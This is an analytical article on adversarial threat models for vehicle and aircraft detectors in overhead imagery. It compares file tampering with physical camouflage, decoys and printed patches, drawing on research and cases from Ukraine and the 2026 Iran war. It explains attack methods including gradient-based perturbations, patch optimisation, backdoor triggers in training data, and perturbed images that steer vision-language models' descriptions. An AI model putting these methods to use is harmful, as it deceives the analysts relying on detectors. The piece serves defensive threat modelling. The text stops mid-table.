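# Choosing an adversarial threat model for object detectors in satellite and aerial imagery

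## How overhead images reach a detector, and what a threat model specifies

An object detector for overhead imagery is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image from a satellite, aircraft or drone and lists the vehicles, ships or aircraft in it, with a position for each. Satellites and drones produce far more images than people can examine, so analysts often look only at the locations the detector lists.

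An attacker can cause a detector to make errors in two ways. A pixel-level attack changes the image data after capture, which requires access to the camera, the radio link or the computers that process the file. A ground-scene attack changes the physical scene before capture, with paint, nets, decoys or printed patches, and the camera then records the altered scene accurately. Hardening a detector against attacks reduces its accuracy and takes computing time, so engineers have to decide which attacks to prepare for. They base that decision on a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits.

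### From the ground to an alert

Meoni, Del Prete and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Use of Raw Multispectral Earth Observation Imagery*, set out the imaging chain of Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission. Sentinel-2's pixels are too coarse for finding cars, but many other missions share its basic operations. Once the steps that sharper satellites and detectors need are added, the chain has nine stages:

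1. The scene. Sunlight reflects off roofs, tarmac, crops and water, and the scene changes from one satellite pass to the next.
2. The atmosphere. Haze and cloud alter the light on its way up.
3. Optics and sensor. A telescope focuses the light on rows of detectors, which record a brightness value for each colour band and each small square of ground. The sharpest commercial satellites record a fine black-and-white band and much coarser colour: ESA, the European Space Agency, gives 0.3 m and 1.2 m for the Pléiades Neo satellites.
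4. On-board processing. The satellite evens out differences between its detectors and compresses the data. Sentinel-2's compression is lossy, so nobody on the ground can recover the exact readings.
5. Downlink. The satellite radios the data to a ground station, where software unpacks it.
6. Ground processing. Software corrects the brightness values, lines up the colour bands and removes the distortions that viewing angle and terrain produce (orthorectification). It can also combine the coarse colour with the fine black-and-white band to make a sharp colour image (pansharpening).
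7. Tiling. Software cuts the scene into squares small enough for the network.
8. Detection. The network processes each tile and outputs boxes with scores.
9. Merging and review. Software converts the boxes from tile coordinates to scene coordinates and joins them in one list, which goes to an analyst or triggers an alert.

WorldView-3, an American commercial satellite, photographs a strip 13.1 km wide at 0.31 m per pixel, according to the *WorldView-3* data sheet. The strip is about 42,000 pixels wide, so spanning it takes more than forty tiles of 1,024 pixels, the size that Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues (2026) feed to their networks in *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation*.

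The order of the stages can change. Foulon and colleagues, most of them at the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, built their chain to run on the satellite, with tiling, detection and merging all done before the downlink. The satellite can then send a few bytes for each ship instead of a whole scene. Energy is the main limit. *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024) estimates that a satellite with a computing budget of roughly 150 kilojoules could process about 22% of observable high-resolution images. When the detector runs in orbit, tampering with files on the ground happens too late to fool it, but may still fool whoever looks at the picture afterwards.

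The same capture can also be delivered with different pixel values. The International Disasters Charter's *Pleiades Neo* page lists three levels of geometric correction, three of brightness correction and encodings of 8, 12 or 16 bits. Airbus (2024), which sells the imagery, also offers HD15, a version in which a proprietary algorithm brightens the colours and sharpens the details.

Networks can be sensitive to such differences even without an attack. Meoni and colleagues describe a flood-mapping network that its developers trained on processed Sentinel-2 images and then flew with a different camera. The developers had to retrain it on images from that camera before it worked acceptably. Foulon and colleagues tried several ways of scaling the input to a wildfire network. With one of them, converting the network to the 8-bit arithmetic of the on-board chip cut its F1 score, which combines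 missed fires and false alarms, from 92% to 0.2%. A threat model for pixel-level attacks therefore has to specify which file the attacker changes and at which stage.

### Boxes, scores and mAP

The ground sample distance of a satellite image is the width of ground that each pixel covers. It grows as the satellite tilts away from looking straight down. For WorldView-3, it increases from 0.31 m to 0.34 m at a tilt of 20 degrees. At 0.3 m, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide fills 15 by 6 pixels, and anything someone paints on its roof has to fit within those pixels.

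The detector reports a car as a bounding box, a rectangle around the object, and an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the box contains any object. To check a box, engineers compare it with one that a person drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU), and usually count the box as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. That threshold is demanding at this scale. A box of the right size that sits two pixels too far to one side of the car shares 60 pixels with the true box, out of 120 that the two cover together, so it only just passes.

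Suppose the car park holds four cars, A to D, and the detector returns four boxes:

| Objectness score | What the box contains | Share of boxes correct so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car A | 1 of 1 |
| 0.90 | car B | 2 of 2 |
| 0.60 | a rubbish skip | 2 of 3 |
| 0.55 | car C | 3 of 4 |

Car D gets no box. Average precision is the mean, over all the cars, of the share in the last column at the row where each car is found, with zero for each car the detector missed. Here it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Benchmarks differ a little in how they smooth this. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes, so with cars as the only class the two are equal. For comparison, the car detector in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) scored 0.50.

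Now suppose an attacker puts a patch on car A that lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.30. Operators normally ignore boxes below some threshold, commonly 0.5, so car A disappears from the analyst's list. If the scoring software keeps low-scoring boxes, as it often does, mAP falls from 0.69 to 0.60. If it first drops every box under 0.5, mAP falls to 0.42. You can't tell from either figure that the car the attacker wanted to hide is gone. Du and colleagues made a similar complaint about average precision and proposed the average objectness reduction rate instead, which is the fraction of its original score that an object loses, averaged over objects. For car A the loss is 68%.

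### Adversarial examples and the two ways to bound them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The definition does not require the change to be small or invisible, although much of the research has assumed that it is.

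That assumption gives the norm-bounded form of the attack. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker looks for a change $d$ that solves

$$\max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + d, y).$$

The norm $\|d\|$ measures the size of the change $d$, and the norm bound $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. The most common choice is the infinity norm, which is the largest shift in any single colour value. A typical bound is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range. The attacker may then change all 3.1 million values in a 1,024-pixel tile with three colours, each by a barely visible amount. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes projected gradient descent, the standard way to search for a good $d$.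 The attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, changes the pixel slightly in that direction, clips the result to the permitted range, and repeats.

The other form is the patch. The attacker picks a small region, which a mask $m$ marks with ones (and zeros everywhere else), and may put any values $p$ inside it:

$$\max_{p} L(\theta, (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p, y),$$

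where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Here the limit is on area, and inside the area there is no limit on strength. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, the first study of such attacks on satellite images in visible light, gave the reason for preferring this form when the attacker works on the ground. A scene can be more than 11 km across, and nobody is going to tint all of it by 3%. A few regions of modest size are the most an attacker could realistically alter.

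The attacker chooses one pattern, and it has to work in every picture the satellite takes of the site, across changes in season, light and viewing angle. The formula above leaves this out, but Czaja and colleagues included it in their version by summing the loss over a series of images of the same site. Their experiments were entirely digital. Software pasted the patches into existing pictures, so each patch stood in for a physical object without going through the first three stages of the chain.

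### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks against the network while it is learning and train it to give the correct answer anyway. As a formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d \in S} L(\theta, x + d, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, where $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to make its average loss under those attacks as low as possible.

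Nearly all of a defender's decisions are about what to include in $S$. With the same architecture, data and optimiser, a different $S$ will still produce a different detector. If $S$ contains every change of up to 8 steps per colour value, training pushes the network to ignore faint patterns spread over the whole tile, but includes no small, garish rectangles on car roofs. Training on patches instead covers those rectangles and leaves out the faint patterns. Engineers have to measure any resistance to attacks outside $S$ before they rely on it. Including every attack in $S$ would have drawbacks too, because Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and generating the attacks takes a lot of computation. In ground-scene attacks, the attacker chooses paint and cloth, and the atmosphere, sensor and processing software affect the resulting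 pixels, so a team also needs a model of the imaging chain to define $S$.

### The parts of a threat model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They call fooling a deployed detector an evasion attack and the resulting harm an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces output that suits the adversary. They treat attacks on the training data separately, as poisoning. A team that trains on imagery it did not collect should also consider poisoning, which requires different defences.

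A threat model first specifies the attacker's goal, which for a detector is to hide a real object, create a false one, or change an object's class, such as from fighter to transport aircraft. The difficulty depends on the goal. YOLOv3, the open-source detector that Du and colleagues attacked, proposes boxes at three scales and several at each position, so hiding a car requires lowering the score of every box that would otherwise detect it, while creating a false alarm requires only one box above the threshold.

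A threat model specifies how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters. Du and colleagues assume this because it is the worst case for the defender, and because a detector may come from open-source code or an attacker may get a copy and reverse-engineer it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network and has two main options. The first is to query the detector and learn from its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 queries are typically enough against image classifiers. The second is a transfer attack, which the attacker optimises on a substitute model and then uses on the real target. An operator can block queries by keeping the detector's outputs private, but can do little about transfer attacks. How well attacks transfer varies considerably.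 Du and colleagues note that printed patches made to hide people from one version of the YOLO detector worked poorly against the next.

The choice between pixel-level and ground-scene attacks depends on the attacker's access, and the NIST vocabulary is too coarse to describe that access well. Vassilev and colleagues list a capability called testing data control, meaning that the attacker can alter the inputs of a deployed model. Someone with write access to the image archive has this capability, but so, in effect, does someone who places a tarpaulin in the scene, because the taxonomy classes physically realizable attacks as evasion. A threat model for overhead imagery must also name the stage of the imaging chain that the attacker can reach.

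A threat model's limits define how much the attacker can change at the point where they intervene, for example through a norm bound. For a ground-scene attack, the limits include the size of the object, the colours a printer can produce, and whether the attacker can return to adjust the object between satellite passes.

The table compares the threat model of Du and colleagues with the usually unstated one that a standard norm-bounded test implies.

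| | Patches of Du and colleagues | Standard norm-bounded test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide cars in one chosen place | Make the output wrong in any way |
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box |
| Access | The scene, before capture | The image file, after capture |
| Limits | A printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roof, or three 3.2 m strips on the ground around the car | At most 8 of 255 steps per colour value, anywhere in the tile |

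The two have only the knowledge row in common. Both also assume an attacker who optimises, which real attackers may not do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The equivalent on the ground would be a net or a coat of paint that nobody had tested against any neural network, and a threat model ought to allow for it.

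Most published results that could help with this choice are digital. *ColorFD* (2026), which itself proposes a patch attack on overhead detectors, notes that researchers still evaluate even physical-world attacks mostly on image files. A team that has to choose or defend a threat model therefore needs to decide which attacks to train its detector against, and what a good score in a digital robustness test lets it conclude about an adversary who can change only what is on the ground.

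## Who could alter the pixels after the image is taken

After capture, an image passes through the satellite operator's computers, often those of a separate company that sells or processes imagery, and finally those of the team that runs the detector. Anyone who can write to the file at any of these points can carry out a pixel-level attack. The same access usually lets them do other things too, so a threat model has to address whether they would bother with a subtle perturbation.

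In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, doubt that an attacker who could change image files would bother adding adversarial perturbations. They write that someone inside the defender's network could probably take "far more destructive actions." They borrow a test from a 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, under which an attack scenario is contrived if the same attacker could use an easier or more effective method. Their argument is only a few sentences long, in a paper mostly about a field trial in which printed patches failed, and they cite no survey of real intrusions, so it should be checked against each kind of access.

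### What each kind of access allows

An intruder in the detector team's own network who wants to hide one lorry could delete its row from the list of detections, or replace the tile with last month's picture of the same place. Neither requires any knowledge of neural networks. The intruder could also steal the imagery or shut the system down, which is presumably closer to what Hartnett and colleagues had in mind.

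If an intruder deletes the row, it comes back when a colleague reruns the detector on the stored tile, whereas a perturbed tile produces the same miss again, and the miss looks like an ordinary detector error. Unlike painting the lorry out, a perturbation also leaves it visible, so someone who compares the tile with another satellite's image will see the lorry in both and suspect nothing. But any analyst who opens the tile will see the lorry too. The perturbation therefore suits an intruder who expects software audits or later comparisons and is fairly sure that nobody will look at that spot on the day. The intruder has some grounds for that confidence if analysts check only the locations a detector lists.

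A perturbation limited to 8 steps can also become easier to see when analysts stretch the contrast of dull scenes, as they routinely do. If the brightness values in a hazy image span a quarter of the range and the viewing software stretches them to fill it, a shift of 8 steps becomes a shift of 32 on the screen.

An insider has the same options as an intruder, plus a legitimate login. An analyst who wants the lorry to go unreported can leave it out of the report. An engineer who trains the network can have a more lasting effect by planting a backdoor, which Xu and colleagues describe as poisoning the training data with a specific trigger. The network gives normal results unless an image contains the trigger, in which case it makes the error the engineer chose. To defend against backdoors, a team needs control over its training data and model versions.

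An imagery supplier can deceive its customers or withhold pictures from them. During the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Vantor, formerly Maxar, blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies told the *Washington Post* that they were not acting on government orders. Customers know when a picture is missing, but if an intruder enters a supplier's systems or someone tampers with its processing software, the supplier may go on delivering pictures that look normal.

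Hartnett and colleagues allow for something like this in a footnote. If one service collects the images and another processes them, an attacker could intercept the images in transit and add adversarial noise. This attacker cannot touch the detector, its threshold or its list of results, which rules out most of the easier methods and leaves only the pixels. A compromised supplier is limited in the same way, so the exception applies wherever the company that handles the pixels does not run the detector. It does not apply when the detector runs on the satellite, as in Foulon and colleagues' chain.

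Interception is the harder of the two to arrange. Ordinary transport encryption, the kind used for online banking, also reveals changes made in transit, so the interceptor needs a stolen key or an unprotected link. Having either, they could use image software to edit the lorry out, which would deceive the analyst as well as the detector. They would have reason to prefer the perturbation only if they expected somebody to compare the delivered image with another.

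An attacker upstream probably doesn't have the customer's network. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may hinder them less than one would hope. Many remote-sensing models start as a public network trained on everyday photographs, which engineers then fine-tune on overhead images. Bai and colleagues optimised a single pattern, within a norm bound, to drive chosen neurons in the public network to high values. They then added the pattern to images and tested them on models fine-tuned from the same network. They used no information about those models' tasks or training data, and reported accuracy drops of 48% and 60% on two benchmarks. The figures don't transfer directly to vehicle detectors, because the tested models sort whole scenes into types such as harbour or car park, and a detector's many overlapping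 boxes may be harder to disturb.

The other difficulty is that the customer may process the image again. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a scene classifier with projected gradient descent and succeeded on every test image that it had originally classified correctly. After they compressed the altered images as JPEGs at quality 50, the success rate fell to 21.6%. The success rate of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, fell from 100% to 28.1%. An attacker who knew about the compression could allow for it when optimising, but the customer can change the settings at any time. Pansharpening and orthorectification also recalculate pixel values, so a perturbation inserted before those steps has to survive them.

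### Why a team might test pixel-level attacks anyway

Testing against an implausible attacker can still be useful. A detector that withstands every change of up to 8 steps per colour value also withstands any sensor noise, rounding or compression error within that limit. This is reasonable to want from a system whose suppliers may alter their processing without much notice.

In practice, no team can test every change. Projected gradient descent finds some damaging ones, but a good score means only that this search found no more. The protection also covers only changes within the bound, which routine processing can exceed. A customer who switches from a standard product to Airbus's HD15 may shift many pixel values by much more than 8 steps.

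Another reason to use a digital test is that it costs less, because it needs no drone, printed sheets or suitable weather. A team can run it overnight on thousands of existing images and use the result to compare two versions of a detector.

Du and colleagues also see digital attacks as a source of training examples. Xu and colleagues describe early experiments on scene classification in which adversarial training made networks much more resistant, although the experimenters tested them only with a simple one-step attack. They did not test whether training on faint perturbations helps against a patch on a roof.

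Neither use requires anyone to have access to the pipeline. A threat model that includes norm-bounded attacks for these reasons should label them as a stress test, so that later readers don't mistake them for a prediction of what an adversary will do.

### Tampering on record

The published cases of falsified satellite images from 2025 and 2026 concern human viewers. In the best-documented case, from early in the 2026 war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned English-language daily, posted a before-and-after pair on X that it claimed showed a destroyed American radar at a base in Qatar. According to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP report, researchers traced the picture to a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, which someone had altered with AI. A row of parked cars stood in the same positions in both versions. Hindustan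 Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reported nearly a million views for the post, and AFP later reported millions. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) pointed out that the base in Bahrain had been damaged, but not in the way the fake showed.

AFP described another forgery from the same war, which purported to show a successful decoy in Iran, an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground that jets had struck. The picture contained gibberish coordinates and carried SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output. Vantor used its own satellite imagery to show that pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger were false. Hindustan Times also mentions fake satellite imagery from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

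Faking satellite images briefly became very easy on 30 July 2026, when Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated a satellite-style image of any place from a typed request. Google withdrew it a day later. NPR had used it to generate images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, in The Straits Times, reports that AFP's testers used it to produce images of an explosion in Paris and a bomb crater in Russia.

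The closest case to a supplier compromise involved news photographs instead of satellite images. The Decoder reports that *Der Spiegel* removed several pictures from its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted that he had supplied images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. Several other newsrooms received pictures by the same route. Each company in the chain trusted the one before it, and customers of resold satellite imagery depend on their suppliers in much the same way.

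None of these reports mentions a detector. Hartnett and colleagues cite no norm-bounded attack on an overhead detector in operational service, and the attacks that Bai, Zhuang and their colleagues describe are experiments on public datasets. The lack of reported cases is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a military operator has little reason to publicise such an attack and a successful one would look like a routine miss. Still, a team can't point to an incident to justify putting norm-bounded attacks at the centre of its threat model.

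The forgeries also differ from adversarial examples in that they show the viewer and the detector the same false scene. If someone adds three convincing aircraft to an image, even a detector that adversarial training has made perfectly robust should report them. Only checking where the image came from, or comparing it with a second image, would help.

### Fog that exists only in the file

FogFool, a fog attack that Zhuang and colleagues call physically plausible, requires access to the image after it is taken, even though real fog would be in the scene. It generates smooth random noise that resembles fog, whitens it, and blends it into the finished picture at 60% fog to 40% image. It then calculates how to change the fog's density at each pixel to raise the classifier's loss, makes a small change, smooths the result, and repeats this 20 times.

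Zhuang and colleagues set no norm bound, and blending in the fog changes pixels by far more than 8 steps. A black pixel moves by at least 31 steps out of 255, and by 153 under the densest fog. When they knew the classifier, the fog changed its answer on about 97% of a set of aerial land-use images, averaged over eight networks. They also optimised the fog against three networks and tested it on five others. It succeeded on 51.58% of the same set, compared with 50.60% for the best conventional attack, and on 83.74% of a larger set, compared with 76.25%. The transfer results don't include untuned fog of the same density, so loss of visibility alone may account for some of the errors.

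Zhuang and colleagues' settings suggest that no one could make this fog outdoors. Untuned fog at the same 60% blend left most networks with over 90% of their normal accuracy, so most of the white-box damage comes from the tuning. That tuning is very slight. It consists of twenty shifts of one brightness step, scaled by 0.8 in the whitening and 0.6 in the blending, so the final picture differs by at most about 10 steps from one with the same fog untuned. Each picture in the land-use set covers about 78 m of ground, which the networks receive as 224 pixels. An attacker would therefore have to control the brightness of real fog to within a few per cent, at points about 35 cm apart across the whole site, at the moment the satellite passed over. Zhuang and colleagues did not attempt this. They altered only image files and tested only classifiers.

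FogFool therefore belongs in a threat model as a pixel-level attack with an unusual limit on its shape. In a 2023 study, Tang and colleagues simulated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares to attack aerial detectors, and each of those effects raises the same question of who could produce that exact pattern over the site. Real haze is still a problem for detectors without any adversary, and teams can test for it with real hazy images.

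### Models that answer questions about images

Some teams now give overhead images to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) showed in *GeoThreat* that small changes to the image file can steer those replies. They paired pictures of different kinds of land cover and altered one, the source, by up to 16 steps per colour value, twice the bound of 8. They optimised the changes so that five public versions of CLIP would represent the source more like the other picture, the target. CLIP is a network that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, and many vision-language models use a similar network to process images.

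They then asked models not used in the optimisation to describe the altered picture in one sentence. They counted the attack as successful when a language model judged the reply similar enough to the tested model's description of the target.

| Model | Success, first direction | Success, second direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat (built for remote sensing) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
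| TeoChat (built for remote sensing) | 70.8% | 72.6% |

One dataset supplies the source and another the target, and the two directions swap these roles. The rate was zero in every case without the attack. The best earlier method reached 29.6% and 39.4% on GPT-5-mini.

These rates are substantial for an attacker with no access to the target model's internals. However, they are for descriptions and labels of whole scenes of 224 by 224 pixels, and Fu and colleagues did not test object detection. Changing a caption from farmland to harbour is not evidence that the same attack would make a detector miss a lorry 15 pixels long.

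The experiment does change who the likely attacker is. People give vision-language models pictures from anywhere, including social media, so the person who posted a picture has all the access the attack requires. Unlike a forgery, a perturbed image could still match the archive when a person compared the two, while the model described a different place. A team that accepts images only from its own satellites and known suppliers has mostly closed this route. If a team also collects images from the open internet and lets a model summarise them, its threat model should treat pixel-level attacks as realistic for that part of the system.

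### Signatures and provenance

When an attack requires changing the image file, the natural defence is to check whether the file has been changed. With a digital signature, the sender computes a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every bit of the image, and signs it with a private key. The receiver recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing one pixel by a single step changes the hash, so making smaller changes does not help the attacker evade the check. Unlike adversarial training, the check does not reduce the detector's accuracy.

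Legitimate processing also changes pixels, so a signature that the satellite applies to raw data will not match the orthorectified, pansharpened image that the customer receives. Each processing stage therefore has to verify its input and sign its output together with a record of the input's hash, the software version and the settings. A customer who doubts an image and can get the raw data can use these provenance records to repeat the processing and compare the results.

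Signs of origin weaker than a digital signature have already failed. SynthID can show that Google's tools made a picture, but its absence doesn't prove that a picture is authentic. Antena 3's *Google retrage funcția AI din Google Earth*, a Romanian report on tests by BBC Verify, says that the testers could get round Google's checks on the Google Earth fakes, and that Google's Gemini chatbot identified some of the fakes as authentic. Java News' *Lufta Digjitale, si Inteligjenca Artificiale po manipulon imazhet satelitore*, an Albanian repost of material credited to Deutsche Welle and the broadcaster RTSH, describes an account that posed as the Chinese imagery firm MizarVision and posted doctored pictures of a refinery in Qatar. The real firm disowned the pictures. If it had signed its genuine images, anyone who checked could have told them from the fakes without waiting for a statement.

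How much a check helps depends on who changed the pixels:

| Who changes the pixels | Check that can expose it | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| An interceptor between two services | The receiver verifies the sender's signature | The interceptor has the signing key |
| An intruder in the detector team's archive | The team verifies the signature again just before detection | The intruder also controls the computer that verifies |
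| An insider on the detector team | Colleagues review access logs and changes | The insider can edit the logs |
| A compromised supplier | The customer compares a second supplier's image of the same place | No second image is available |

The threat in the last row is the most troublesome, because a compromised supplier can sign an altered image with a valid key. Vantor exposed the Niamey pictures by comparing them with independent imagery. That check depends on suppliers releasing images promptly, and the delays and blocks of 2026 affected the places where customers were most likely to want it.

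These checks show only that the file still matches what the camera recorded. If someone has painted the roof of the lorry, the camera records the paint, the operator signs the image, and every later signature is valid.

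## What an adversary can alter on the ground

An attacker who alters the scene on the ground usually already owns the target. For example, an air force that wants to hide its bombers can cover them. Physical access to the target is far easier to get than write access to an image archive, but it has limits.

An attacker with access to the image files can tailor the change to each picture, but one working on the ground has to choose a pattern before the satellite passes, without seeing the picture in which it will appear. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of this limit using rendered drone images and a network that labels each pixel as vehicle or something else. They used software to place a 2 m decal on the vehicle's roof in 24 of the images. When they optimised a separate printable decal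 for each picture, the attack succeeded on all 24. When one decal had to serve every vehicle, height and placement, it succeeded on ten.

The owner also has to keep using the object. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) judged vehicle camouflage by the cost and difficulty of installing it and by how much it hinders the driver. They kept their patterns off the windows, built them from blocks about 15 cm wide and limited the number of colours. In rendered images, the more practical patterns hid vehicles less well. Changing the vehicle's shape as well made the attack roughly as strong as an unrestricted pattern, but the owner would have to alter the bodywork.

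### Nets, paint, decoys and patches

A net covers a vehicle, hiding it from human viewers as well as detectors. Using one requires no knowledge of any detector, but the crew has to remove it before driving away. Paint on the vehicle changes its colours but not its size or shadow. An adversary can also create a false object by painting it on the ground or by using a built or inflatable dummy, which has height and casts a shadow. Objects laid on a target, such as tyres, break up its familiar shape.

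A printed patch covers only a small part of the target, or none of it. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) designed patches that can lie on the ground beside an aircraft. They argue that a patch stuck to the aircraft is less convenient and more likely to arouse suspicion. The largest drops in average precision they reported were 87.86% against the detector they optimised the patches on and 85.48% against other detectors. Those figures come from composited patches, though the team also ran physical tests on scaled-down scenes.

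The entries on cost and lifetime in this table are estimates from the materials and labour that each method needs.

| Means | Error it can cause | Cost | How long it lasts | What an analyst would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net over a vehicle | Missed object | A net, and crew time at every move | Until the vehicle moves | Perhaps a net, but not what is under it |
| Paint on a vehicle | Missed object or wrong class | Paint, and time out of service | Months, or until engineers retrain the detector | The vehicle, sometimes more easily than before |
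| Outline painted on the ground | False object | Paint | Months, unless someone parks on it | A flat shape with no shadow, if the image is sharp |
| Built or inflatable dummy | False object | One dummy per false target | Until an observer sees that it never moves | Little in one image, more over several |
| Tyres or other objects on an aircraft | Missed object or wrong class | Scrap material, and clearing it before each flight | Until the next flight | An aircraft with tyres on it |
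| Printed patch | Any of the three | Printing, computing, and a detector to optimise against | Until it fades or engineers change the detector | A bright rectangle, unless the design hides it |

A pattern painted on a lorry to fool detection software may last a year, but it stops being useful once the other side has trained a detector on pictures of lorries painted that way.

### What images from the war in Ukraine show

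The best-documented recent cases come from Russian airfields. A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber with car tyres on its wings and fuselage at Engels, a base about 300 miles from Ukraine. A month later, Planet Labs photographed an outline of a Tu-95 on the tarmac there, according to The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* (2023). The outline had a dark cockpit, and tyres lay across it as they did on the real bomber next to it. A second outline looked half finished.

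In April 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published images of fighter aircraft painted on the concrete at Kirovskoe airfield in Crimea. It said similar paintings had appeared at at least 12 other Russian bases, as Forces News' *Unhappy landings* reported. One image showed a helicopter standing on a painted Su-30, and the ministry said helicopters regularly landed on the outlines. An earlier ministry update, covered in Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs*, showed a real Kilo-class submarine in port beside a painted one.

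There is much less evidence of how these alterations affect software. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained the tyres on its aircraft. Some observers thought they were shields against drones. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* argued that they break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that compare their sensor image with a stored one.

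In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion of AI, saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. However, her quoted words are about how models behave, not why Russia used the tyres, and include no test result or error rate. A missile that matches infrared pictures works differently from a detector that searches satellite tiles in visible light, so success against the missile would be weak evidence about the detector.

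The War Zone judged that the painted bombers are easy to tell from real ones in high-resolution commercial images and that radar satellites would show they are flat, although they might still work against coarse imagery. It did not test a detector. An analyst can also spot the helicopter parked on a fighter by comparing images from two dates, which a detector that processes each image separately can't do.

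The most recent example is Russian Ural and KAMAZ lorries painted with black-and-white stripes over their bodies, wheels and tyres. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* compares the stripes to the dazzle paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to make it harder for submarine commanders to judge a ship's speed, direction and size. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), expects the stripes to confuse an AI system because striped lorries are unlikely to appear in its training data. This is plausible, but nobody quoted in these reports gives a measured drop in detection.

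Striped paint may have little effect on thermal cameras, and in open country it makes a lorry easier for a person to see, which matters because human operators still fly the drones. In *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Chapple cites AI experts who say that any vivid pattern will work only for a short time.

Both armies have also used dummies to draw fire, Ukraine more than Russia according to The War Zone. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone by itself, and that a decoy also had to reproduce the real aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the routine activity around it. A single visible-light image contains only part of that information, so a dummy launcher that fails Allvin's standard might still fool a detector that processes one image at a time.

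### Does optimisation beat simpler means?

All of these wartime examples could be conventional deception, in which people choose a pattern because it looks right, or confusing, to them. A computer makes an optimised pattern by adjusting it over many thousands of steps to lower one detector's scores. Hartnett and colleagues argue that such a pattern is a serious threat only if it works at least about as well as ordinary camouflage and decoys. They suggest comparing a patch with printed pictures of other objects or textures that might fool the model. They say they didn't run that comparison because their project was limited in scope, and that the omission mattered less because their own printed patches had no effect from the air.

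They did run a partial version on image files, comparing trained patches with untrained patches of the same size that contained random starting values. The table gives their results for 160-pixel-wide patches. One detector was trained to find cars in aerial photographs, and the other to find a Humvee, an American military vehicle, in drone footage. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and both scores are averages over a range of strict IoU thresholds.

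| | No patch | Untrained patch | Trained patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, mAP | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Cars, recall | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
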